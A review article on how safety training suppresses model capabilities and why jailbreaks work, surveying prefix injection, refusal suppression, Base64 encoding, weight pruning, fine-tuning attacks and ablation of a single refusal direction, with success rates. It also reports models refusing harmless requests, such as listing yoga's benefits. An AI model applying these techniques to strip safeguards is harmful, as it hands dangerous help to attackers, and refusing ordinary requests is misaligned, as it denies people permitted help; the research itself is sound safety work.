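# Mechanistic explanations of jailbreaks: why aligned models keep the capabilities that safety training suppresses

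## How safety training, jailbreaks and interpretability methods work

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to refuse requests for harmful help, such as instructions for building a weapon or breaking into someone's computer. A jailbreak is an input or intervention that makes a model trained this way give a harmful answer it would normally refuse to give. Researchers seeking mechanistic explanations of jailbreaks look for the cause in what the network computes between reading a request and answering it.

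A model may refuse even a mild request that it is able to answer. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, asked an early Anthropic model, Claude v1.3, what tools a person would need to cut down a stop sign. Claude refused, but it answered when they sent the same question in Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. The model could evidently decode the question, and it already knew the answer when it refused.

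Refusals in much newer systems can also depend on wording. In June 2026, researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to review code containing security flaws for security issues, and it refused. They then asked it to fix the code, and in several manual steps turned its output into scripts that test the patches. The US government imposed export controls over this "jailbreak". Willison (2026), relaying security specialist Kate Moussouris's account, agrees with her that this was absurd, since fixing bugs is what coding models are for.

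### Pretraining and safety training

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer splits an enormous body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives a higher probability to each token that comes next. In symbols, pretraining lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. The text includes chemistry, medicine and descriptions of software flaws, and a network cannot predict such text well without learning much of its content, so the model acquires harmful knowledge before safety training starts.

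Developers can try to filter harmful material out of the training data before training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, judge this promising against complex harms, such as help with weapons, but less so against simple ones, such as offensive text. The datasets are too large for developers to be sure they have removed everything. Some of the knowledge is also worth keeping, because people need the same coding skills to repair a system as to attack it.

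Safety training is the later stage that teaches a model to refuse. It uses three main methods, often in combination. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects example answers, including refusals of harmful requests, and trains the model to predict them just as it predicted text before. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers, a second network learns to predict the ratings, and the developer adjusts the model to raise the average of

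r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

Here r is the predicted rating of answer y to request x, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before this stage, and β sets how strongly training penalises divergence from π₀. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a rating network. It takes pairs of answers to the same request and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, measuring both against π₀. When the request is harmful, the preferred answer is a refusal.

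All three methods score answers, and none of them contains a term for erasing knowledge. A model that could still explain how to do the harmful thing, but gives a high probability to refusing, satisfies the objective as well as a model that has forgotten. Safety training can therefore suppress a capability without removing it. A model no longer shows a suppressed capability by default but can show it again with little or no new learning, whereas restoring a removed capability takes about as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it.

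Anthropic's current products show how much capability safeguards can suppress. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as one underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5, an earlier version from June 2026, could significantly help well-resourced threat actors without safeguards. But much of the suppression happens outside the network, in separate AI systems called classifiers that watch for risky requests. In Fable 5, they passed cybersecurity queries to a weaker model. A commercial product's refusal may therefore come from the model or from the classifiers around it, and only a refusal from the model needs to be explained by the model's internal workings.

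### Families of jailbreak and their present success

Most familiar jailbreaks are prompts that people write. Some set up a role or a fictional scene that calls for the harmful answer. Some make innocent-looking demands about the answer's form that make it hard to refuse. Others disguise the request by encoding it, translating it or splitting it into pieces, hide it among unrelated tasks, or build up to it over many turns of conversation.

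Software can also write jailbreak prompts. *SoK* (Zhao, Li and Sun, 2025), a survey of jailbreaks and their causes, describes programs that search for effective token substitutions, language models that propose and refine prompts, and models trained on past successes to produce new ones. Attackers with more access than a chat window may not need to disguise their requests. They can use prefilling, which sets the opening words of the model's answer before the model continues it. Anyone who holds the weights can also retrain the network or alter its internal values as it runs.

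The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully under that jailbreak. The rate depends on what the tester counts as success. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer, whatever its quality or accuracy. Companies and attackers also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. An attacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, but Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

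How much effort it takes to jailbreak a frontier model is often more informative than whether it can be done. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looks for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that work across a range of harmful requests. It found one in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). But the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose about fortyfold between two models released six months apart. Davies, who works at AISI, writes in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that it rose from ten minutes to seven hours.

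Protection against jailbreaks varies by topic and by model. Davies reports that it took about five hours to get help with biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were fifteen times easier to break than closed ones. Scores on capability benchmarks accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies concludes that gains in resistance come from engineering effort and that greater intelligence does not in itself make a model safer.

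Both attacks and defences have advanced in 2026. In February AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the hours of expert labour that jailbreaks required are now a weaker barrier. In September OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than its predecessor, after tests that included jailbreaks from earlier rounds and new automated attacks. Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI credits new training of the model itself. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic responded to the export-control episode with a new classifier, which blocks the technique in question in over 99% of cases.

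These are large improvements, but a refusal rate on test requests doesn't measure how likely a persistent attacker is to fail. In data on models released up to July 2025, Bengio and colleagues found that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time.

### The first explanation: two failures of training

Most later work starts from an explanation by Wei and colleagues. They inferred from how developers train models that safety training could fail in two ways, then built attacks to test this.

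They called the first "competing objectives". A safety-trained model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can make the first two conflict with the third. In their prefix-injection attack, the user asks the model to begin its answer with a harmless, agreeable phrase. Training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so the model complies. In ordinary text, a refusal would be very unlikely to follow that phrase, so the model continues with the harmful answer. Refusal suppression works similarly, by telling the model not to use the normal wording of refusals.

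The second failure is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model acquires skills with kinds of text on which it was never trained to refuse. For example, a large model learns Base64 from its pretraining text, but the examples used to teach refusal probably contain nothing like it.

The main test used 32 harmful requests from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) by OpenAI and Anthropic. The team tried 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, whose sizes are unpublished, and labelled the answers by hand. For several attacks, they also tested a control that kept the general form but changed the part that was supposed to make the attack work.

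| Share of the 32 requests answered | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 3% | 0% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% |
| Control: a plain greeting as the prefix | 6% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% |
| Control: the same rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 for both request and answer | 34% | 38% |
| Base64 for the request only | 9% | 0% |
| Base64 for the answer only | 6% | 3% |
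| Most effective combination of attacks | 94% | 84% |

The control results mostly match the theory's predictions, but the numbers are small. On GPT-4, prefix injection succeeded on seven of the 32 requests (22%) and its control on two (6%). Prefix injection never worked on Claude. Claude also refused every role-play request, apparently because Anthropic had trained against role play, while one popular role-play prompt worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4. Claude was still vulnerable to other attacks, and for each of the 32 requests, at least one method succeeded on each model. On a further 317 requests that the team had not seen while designing the attacks, at least one of the three best methods succeeded on 96% for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude.

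The most revealing result on mismatched generalisation came from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Base64 worked on only 3% of requests, and 91% of the outcomes were unclear, because the model could not read the encoding. GPT-4 could read it and was more vulnerable for that reason. Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would not fix jailbreaks and might make new ones possible. They thought it would not resolve competing objectives either, since the RLHF objective itself penalises the model for moving away from what it was before. Two years later, Davies found a weak correlation between capability and resistance, which fits their view.

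Later papers still use both categories. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines them by sorting attacks according to the domains that training covers, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model can resist individually.

Both categories describe training and outputs, but not the steps in between. When Claude answered the Base64 question, it may have failed to detect that the request was harmful, or it may have detected the harm but failed to refuse. The answer would look the same either way, but the two faults need different repairs. Wei and colleagues could not examine the models' internals because the models were closed. They described their confirmation as indirect, and left it to future research whether the results of safety training "can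 be mechanistically interpreted".

### Looking inside a transformer

Researchers have studied that question mostly in open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters (weights), where they can read and change every internal value.

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers, for each token of the text. This vector is called the residual stream, and every layer reads it and adds to it. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it and runs the network again, so the model's first words become input for all the words that follow. Prefix injection and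 prefilling both exploit this dependence. It matters even more if safety training mainly changes those first few words, which is the hypothesis of shallow safety alignment.

Chat software also wraps each request in a chat template, a set of fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The tokens between the request and the answer are called post-instruction tokens. By then the model has processed the whole request but generated none of its answer, so these tokens are a natural place to look for a decision to refuse.

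Researchers often look for a direction, a line in the space of internal activations (the values the network computes for a particular input) along which a concept or behaviour varies. The best-known example here is the refusal direction. Removing it reduces refusal, and adding it causes refusal.

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a network's internal mechanisms relate to its behaviour, and its methods differ in what they can prove. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as the harmfulness of a request, from the network's activations. A successful probe shows a correlation between the activations and the property, which means the information is present, but the model may not use it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that probing studies between 2016 and 2019 catalogued a wide range of such information, and they urge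 caution about what its presence implies.

Ablation removes a component or a direction from the model. If the model then stops refusing, what was removed was necessary for refusal, at least on the inputs tested. Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another. If patching activations from a refused request into the run for a harmless request makes the model refuse, those activations are sufficient to cause refusal. Steering also tests sufficiency, by adding a direction to the residual stream while the model runs. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. If a feature is active when the model refuses, that shows only a correlation, and ablating or steering the feature is needed to test whether it causes refusal.

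Zhao and colleagues put interventions of this sort into one formula, the average causal effect:

ACE = E[y | do(x = 1)] − E[y | do(x = 0)].

In a jailbreak study, x might record whether a given neuron (a single unit of the network) is active, and y whether the output is harmful. The notation do(x) means that the experimenter sets x instead of only observing it. To test one neuron, researchers set its activation to zero, let the model answer, and check whether a judge's verdict on the answer changes. A model has too many neurons to test each one this way, so researchers also fit a logistic regression that predicts safe or unsafe outcomes from the activations, and treat the neurons with the largest weights as the most influential. This regression is a probe, so it shows only which activations predict the outcome, and researchers still have to switch off the neurons it identifies to learn whether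 they affect the outcome.

Interventions can also mislead. Removing a component that a model needs for language in general will stop it from refusing, so an ablation study has to check that the model still answers ordinary prompts properly. If the ablation has no effect, another component may have compensated for the missing one. Steering activations far enough along some direction may cause a refusal through a mechanism the model never uses on its own.

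## What safety training changes in a model's weights

Researchers investigate whether harmful knowledge survives safety training by comparing a model's weights before and after the training, then tracing how the differences affect its activations. Some early work studied toxic language instead of refusal because even small models produce toxic text and software can score it.

### How DPO silences toxic neurons in GPT-2

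Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, an old OpenAI model with 355 million parameters and no safety training. It readily continues a hostile sentence with an insult.

Each of its 24 MLP layers contains 4,096 neurons, and each neuron has two vectors of weights. The key vector kᵢ determines when the neuron fires, and the value vector vᵢ is what the neuron then adds to the residual stream. If x is the residual stream on entering the layer, the layer adds

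Σᵢ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ.

The function σ leaves positive numbers almost unchanged and maps negative ones close to zero, so a neuron fires when x · kᵢ is positive.

To find the neurons responsible for toxic text, Lee and colleagues trained a probe that used the last layer's activations to tell toxic comments from harmless ones with 94% accuracy. They then selected the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. Many of these vectors raised the probability of swear words, slurs and insults. To test whether these vectors cause toxic text, the team subtracted one of them from the residual stream as the model answered 1,199 prompts that elicit extremely toxic text. The average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.305.

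Next they trained the model with DPO on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, one ordinary and one toxic. Toxicity fell to 0.208. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, increased only from 21.7 to 23.3.

Training barely changed the weights. The cosine similarity between each set of weights before and after training was above 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The toxic neurons kept nearly the same keys and values but fired much less on the same prompts, because the residual stream reaching them had changed.

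In a toy example, a toxic neuron has the key (1, 0) and the residual stream is (0.4, 1). Their dot product is 0.4, so the neuron fires. If earlier layers add a shift of (−0.6, 0), the residual stream becomes (−0.2, 1) and the dot product falls to −0.2. The neuron stops firing, although its own weights are unchanged. The second coordinate, which can represent all the other information the model has computed about the text, is still 1.

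The shift comes largely from neurons in earlier layers that are not firing. In GPT-2, these silent neurons have slightly negative outputs, so DPO produces the shift by nudging their value vectors in the opposite direction. To continue the toy case, take a hundred silent neurons, each with an output of −0.1, and add (0.06, 0) to each one's value vector. Each now contributes an extra (−0.006, 0), and together they produce the whole shift of (−0.6, 0). Lee and colleagues suspect that the shift is spread across so many weights because DPO's penalty for diverging from the original model favours many tiny changes over a few large ones.

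They then reversed the effect by enlarging the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons, which brought toxicity back to 0.458, about where it started, with no loss of fluency. They describe this as widening the regions in which the neurons fire, but multiplying a key by a positive number can't change the sign of x · kᵢ. In the toy case it would only make −0.2 more negative. The method presumably works on tokens where DPO had weakened a neuron without silencing it. Either way, the model could still produce toxic text through those neurons, but that doesn't prove that DPO had reduced toxicity mainly by silencing them.

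### How much the toxic neurons explain

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) tested whether DPO works mainly by silencing toxic neurons. In four models that had not undergone DPO, the researchers used activation patching to set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average post-DPO activations. If silencing these neurons were the main mechanism, patching should have reproduced most of the drop in toxicity. It reproduced 24% of the drop in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

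The rest of the effect came from small changes across the whole network. After DPO, just over half of all MLP neurons wrote less in the toxic direction, and the others wrote more. Toxicity fell because the total decrease exceeded the total increase, though both were large. Among the neurons that reduced toxicity, those whose value vectors pointed towards it became less active, and those whose value vectors pointed away from it became more active. Patching all of these neurons at once reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and almost as much in Llama and Gemma.

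This last result is weaker than it looks, because Yang and colleagues had selected the neurons for reducing toxicity. To avoid this problem, they ran a second experiment without using any activations from after DPO. They slightly adjusted about half of the neurons in each model, up or down depending on the direction of each neuron's value vector. This matched or beat DPO in all four models, although the continuations resembled real text somewhat less.

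Yang and colleagues therefore confirm half of the earlier account. The value vectors had again barely changed (a cosine similarity of 0.99), so the models kept the ability to produce toxic text, but the mechanism suppressing it involves far more than a few silenced neurons. They infer that a small disturbance almost anywhere in the network might bring the behaviour back. However, they didn't test jailbreaks, and their models were trained only to continue sentences more politely, not to recognise and refuse harmful requests.

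### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) had reached a similar conclusion using a different method a few months before the GPT-2 study, in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. It is hard to say exactly what a language model can do, so they built small transformers with abilities they had chosen.

In their main experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a model to count letters in a string, almost always the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count b, using strings that often or always contained exactly one more b than a. This let the model take a shortcut by counting a and adding one. If f is the original ability, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where g is "add one". They call g a wrapper.

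The model seemed from its answers to have lost the ability to count a's. But deleting between 5 and 15 neurons let it count them again and made it worse at counting b's. A probe could also still read the number of a's from the network's activations.

They repeated the test with small language models trained on simple stories. The models could write stories with plot twists, and the researchers fine-tuned them not to. Probes still found most of the information about twists inside the models. More training on the original data then revived the ability faster than it taught twists to a control model that had never seen any. Two of the fine-tuned models and the control all started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 training steps, the fine-tuned models had reached 56% and 44%, and the control had reached 31%. Nearly all the percentages in this test are multiples of one-sixteenth, which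 suggests very small samples. The training loss is firmer evidence, since the controls' loss never fell to the level that the fine-tuned models reached within 300 steps.

Calling safety training a wrapper implies that the original computation still runs, or could easily run again, and that a small change separates the old behaviour from the new. That change need not be in one place. The letter-counting wrappers were concentrated in a few neurons, whereas DPO spread its changes over the network. The term also doesn't imply that a prompt can remove the wrapper. Jain and colleagues removed theirs by editing or retraining the weights.

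How well the old ability survived fine-tuning also depended on the learning rate and the data. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights, and most of these results come from fine-tuning at a hundredth of the pretraining rate. At a tenth of the pretraining rate, and with data that offered no shortcut, fine-tuning did change what the network attended to.

The analogy with refusal is imperfect too. The fine-tuned model needed the number of a's in order to "add one", so preserving the old ability helped it do the new task. A model doesn't need to work out how to build a weapon in order to refuse to explain it. If that knowledge survives safety training, it must be for other reasons, such as that the weights change only slightly or that the same chemistry is useful in harmless answers.

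### How safety training separates unsafe inputs

To refuse only harmful requests, a model has to process them differently from harmless ones. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied how training creates that difference. They invented an artificial language in which every input combines a task with an object. A task like "design" is harmless when applied to a bicycle and harmful when applied to a bomb, so the model has to consider the combination. The researchers taught small transformers to follow instructions in this language, and then to give a fixed null answer to the unsafe ones. For the second stage, they compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a form of unlearning that also lowers the probability of the unsafe answer.

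Safety training changes a weight matrix W in one of a model's last MLP layers to W + ΔW. Jain and colleagues found that ΔW had a strong effect on unsafe inputs and almost none on safe ones. The output of ΔW also lay largely in the null space of Wᵀ, the set of output directions that W cannot produce from any input.

In two dimensions, suppose that W turns an activation (a, b) into (a, 0), and that safety training adds ΔW, which turns (a, b) into (0, b). A safe request with activation (1, 0) gives (1, 0) both before and after training. An unsafe request with activation (1, 1) gives (1, 0) before training and (1, 1) after it, and later layers can use the new second coordinate to produce a refusal. Training leaves the first coordinate, which carries the original computation, unchanged. If a jailbreak rephrases the same unsafe request so that its activation is (1, 0.1), the output is also (1,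 0.1), which is almost the same as for a safe request, and the model answers.

Jain and colleagues built artificial jailbreaks based on competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Against the models trained with DPO, the weakest attack worked 31.5% of the time and the strongest 97.2%. The stronger attacks produced activations closer to those from safe inputs, and ΔW hardly affected the strongest ones. But the team analysed only successful attacks, so these comparisons show only a correlation between avoiding the effect of ΔW and getting an answer.

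Better causal evidence comes from an experiment that varied the size of the change by replacing the trained weights with W + αΔW, where W is the weights before safety training and ΔW is the change training made. As α rose from 0 to 1, safe and unsafe inputs moved further apart inside the model. Raising α above 1 made the model trained with supervised fine-tuning more resistant to jailbreaks without harming its performance on safe inputs.

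The null-space result is meaningful only with a comparison. The matrix usually has more outputs than inputs, so it cannot reach much of the output space, and even a random change would fall partly in the null space. Jain and colleagues therefore compared safety training with ordinary instruction training and found that the changes from safety training lay further into the null space.

They also found that safe and unsafe inputs form separate clusters in the chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. In those models, however, they measured the change from the base model to the finished chat model, so that change includes learning to follow instructions as well as learning to refuse.

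### Sparse safety weights without a safety subspace

Another line of research asks how much of a real chat model is needed for refusal. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, a different team from the one behind *Jailbroken*, tested Llama-2-chat with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They scored each weight w by

|w · ∂L/∂w|,

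where L is the negative log-probability of a given answer. The score estimates how much L would change if w were set to zero.

Wei and colleagues scored the weights twice, once for their importance to refusing harmful requests and once for their importance to ordinary helpful answers. Deleting the weights that mattered most for refusals stopped the 7-billion-parameter model from refusing, but it also lowered average accuracy on six standard tests from 0.58 to about 0.35. They then spared the weights that also mattered for ordinary answers. Deleting less than 3% of the weights in this way raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%, while accuracy stayed above 0.5. The deleted weights were ones needed for refusing, as distinct from those that produce the harmful answer. The researchers counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, so the success rate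 may include useless answers.

Probes were a poor guide to which parts of the model mattered for refusal. Probes on more than half of the attention heads in the 7-billion-parameter model could tell harmful requests from harmless ones with over 95% accuracy, but deleting the highest-scoring heads stopped refusals less effectively than deleting the selected weights.

If refusal depends on so few weights, freezing them might protect the model. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal. Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model, using ordinary instructions and freezing the weights with the highest safety scores.

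| Share of weights frozen | Attack success after 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 29% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped only when there was very little fine-tuning. With 50 examples, freezing almost half the weights made no difference. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen weights.

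Some defences against such fine-tuning assume that safety occupies its own subspace, a set of directions in weight space that developers could shield from later training. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They extracted the directions along which the weights changed most between the base model and the aligned model. They did the same for base models they had fine-tuned only on safe answers.

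Any training, useful or harmful, seems to have a large effect along these directions, so they do not appear to be specific to safety. When Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems and kept only the part of the update along the dominant directions, the models gained more mathematical skill than when the researchers kept an equally large random part. When the researchers did the same with harmful examples, the models became more harmful.

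They also tried to filter harm out of a training set that was four-fifths mathematics and one-fifth harmful examples. Training Qwen-2.5-7B on this set raised its accuracy on mathematics from 0.74 to 0.81 and its harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on a five-point scale. Every filter that removed some of the harm also removed some of the gain in mathematics. The results were the same for a model whose safety training had used only DPO.

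The two papers appear to conflict because they asked different questions. Both tested a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, so the choice of model can't explain the difference. Wei and colleagues searched for parts that a finished model needs in order to refuse, and deliberately excluded any it also needs for other work. Ponkshe and colleagues asked whether the largest changes made by alignment were specific to safety, without that exclusion. Refusal can depend on a small set of weights even if most of what alignment changed also serves other purposes. The freezing experiment fits both findings, since it shows that later training can take effect without changing the weights that refusal currently uses.

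Wei and colleagues found a set of linear components, about 2.5% of the total, whose removal broke refusal. These components were orthogonal to the ones most important for ordinary answers. Ponkshe and colleagues later concluded that safety is not linearly separable at all, in weights or in activations, but their evidence doesn't establish that.

Ponkshe and colleagues found that the activations from harmful and harmless prompts occupy heavily overlapping subspaces. But two groups can occupy the same subspace and still be easy to separate. Suppose that harmful prompts produce the activations (2, 1) and (−2, 1), and harmless ones produce (2, −1) and (−2, −1). Each pair spans the whole plane, so the overlap is total, but the second coordinate is positive for harmful prompts and negative for harmless ones. This explains how the chat models could show separate clusters for safe and unsafe inputs.

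### Different training methods build different refusal circuits

These studies used different models and different kinds of training, so it is hard to tell which of their disagreements come from the training. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three methods on the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. The first was supervised fine-tuning. The second was supervised fine-tuning on answers that began with reasoning about whether the request was safe. The third was odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which learns from preferred and rejected answers, as DPO does, but without comparing the model being trained with its original version.

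The methods produced very different behaviour. The table shows the share of 2,000 adversarial harmful prompts each model answered, and then the share of 250 harmless but alarming-looking prompts it refused.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56% / 6% | 59% / 0.4% | 51% / 17% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48% / 60% | 44% / 36% | 35% / 62% |
| With reasoning | 45% / 43% | 39% / 0.8% | 37% / 24% |
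| ORPO | 22% / 34% | 3% / 32% | 19% / 32% |

Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching to find the circuit of attention heads and MLPs that cause or oppose refusals. The circuit depended on both the training method and the model being trained. In Llama, the most influential component after supervised fine-tuning was an attention head that opposed refusal. After training with reasoning, it was an MLP near the end of the network that promoted refusal, and after ORPO the effect was spread over several MLPs. In Gemma, many components contributed similarly to refusals after supervised fine-tuning or ORPO, while training with reasoning produced an uneven circuit dominated by MLPs. Qwen relied mainly on MLPs after every training method.

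The models also differed in which attacks they were vulnerable to. Supervised fine-tuning left Llama and Gemma especially vulnerable to role play and similar framings, which Nguyen and colleagues connect with the importance of attention heads in those models. Qwen resisted such framings better but remained vulnerable to encoded requests. The connection with attention heads is plausible but unproven, since the study covered only three models and included no experiment that changed the circuit and then repeated the attacks.

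The models also differed in how entangled safety was with other abilities, which may be another reason researchers disagree about safety subspaces. When the team steered the fine-tuned Llama strongly towards refusal, its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 35.5% to zero. The fine-tuned Gemma stayed between 53% and 55% under steering.

The comparison is less controlled than intended because ORPO requires pairs of answers and so used a different training set, with about 11,000 prompts instead of the 20,000 used for the other methods. Some of ORPO's effect may therefore come from the data. The importance rankings of components were also unstable in some models, particularly in Gemma after supervised fine-tuning and ORPO.

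*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that the method matters. Du and colleagues extracted a refusal direction from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, before any safety training, and added it to the activations of two models derived from that base model. The version with supervised fine-tuning refused 85% of inputs, more than the base model did when the direction was added to each. The direction had less effect on the official instruct version, whose training included DPO. Du and colleagues suggest that DPO may have reduced that model's tendency to refuse, but they did not test this.

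## The internal signal that produces a refusal

Safety training makes small changes to many weights, but their combined effect on the activations may be much simpler. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction in the residual stream that controls refusal.

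### Finding the direction and testing it

The researchers ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the post-instruction tokens. For a given layer and token, they averaged the activations over each set of instructions and took the difference in means:

r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless.

This gave one candidate for each combination of layer and token. They kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions while changing little else.

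Let r̂ be r scaled to length 1. To remove the direction from an activation x, they subtracted the part of x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂.

Suppose a toy model's residual stream has two numbers instead of thousands, with a harmful mean of (4, 1) and a harmless mean of (1, 1). The difference r is (3, 0), so the unit vector r̂ is (1, 0). A harmful request with the activation (3.5, 2) has a component of 3.5 along r̂, and removing it leaves (0, 2). The second coordinate is unchanged, and in a real model the remaining coordinates hold nearly everything else the network has computed about the request. Adding r to a harmless request at (1, 2) moves it to (4, 2), which is as far along r̂ as the average harmful request.

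The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Erasing the direction at every layer and token made them refuse far fewer and give unsafe answers, which suggests that the direction is necessary for refusal. Adding r at one layer made the models refuse harmless instructions too, so the direction also seems to be sufficient. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

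The evidence that refusal requires this direction is weaker in some models. On a second set of 159 harmful requests, removing the direction raised the attack success rate of Qwen 72B from 8.5% to 78%. For Llama-2 7B, the rate after removal was 79.9% without the model's default system prompt, a standing instruction that includes safety guidelines, but only 22.6% with it. The researchers had erased the direction throughout the model, so the remaining refusals must have had another cause.

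### Why refusal looks separate from capability

Arditi and colleagues then tested whether removing the refusal direction had damaged the models' other abilities. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 79.9% before the removal, and 90.8% on school mathematics, compared with 91.2%. If the model needed the refusal direction to recall chemistry or to reason, removing it should have lowered these scores more. The method used harmful questions but no harmful answers, so the content of the models' answers must have come from what they already knew. This is more direct evidence of suppressed capability than the small weight changes are, although the researchers used a classifier that detects unsafe text and did not check whether the harmful instructions would work.

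Anyone who holds a model's weights can make the same change permanent.

Only the score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, fell consistently. Llama-3 70B, for example, dropped from 61.8% to 59.5%. The test covers conspiracy theories and stereotypes, so its questions are similar to the ones that models refuse.

Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof. They named the "refusal direction" for its effect, and they say it might represent something else, such as harm or danger.

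The direction's control over refusal seems to come from safety training. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) compared published versions of OLMo-2-1B from successive stages of its training. Removing the direction had almost no effect on the base model, which rarely refused anyway. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all harmful requests, and removing the direction made it refuse fewer. The effect was larger after DPO, but the stages also differed in their data, so DPO may not be the cause. These results are compatible with the earlier finding that a direction taken from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B causes refusal when added to models derived from it. A base model may already have a representation that later training connects to refusal.

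### Cones and independent directions

A difference in means yields only one direction, so it cannot show whether other directions would work as well. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched directly for directions that cause refusal when added and stop it when removed, without changing the answers to harmless requests.

They found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. If b₁ to b_N are perpendicular directions, the cone contains every combination

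λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N,

where no λ is negative and at least one is positive. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane. The researchers sampled 256 directions from each cone and removed them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. As they added dimensions, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, especially in the smaller Qwen2.5 models. Larger models may have room for more such directions, since the residual stream holds 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one.

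Removing their directions also had smaller side effects. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the difference-in-means direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 47.8, while removing a direction found by their search lowered it only to 51.4. Some of the damage that Arditi and colleagues saw may therefore have come from an imprecise estimate of the direction rather than from the loss of refusal.

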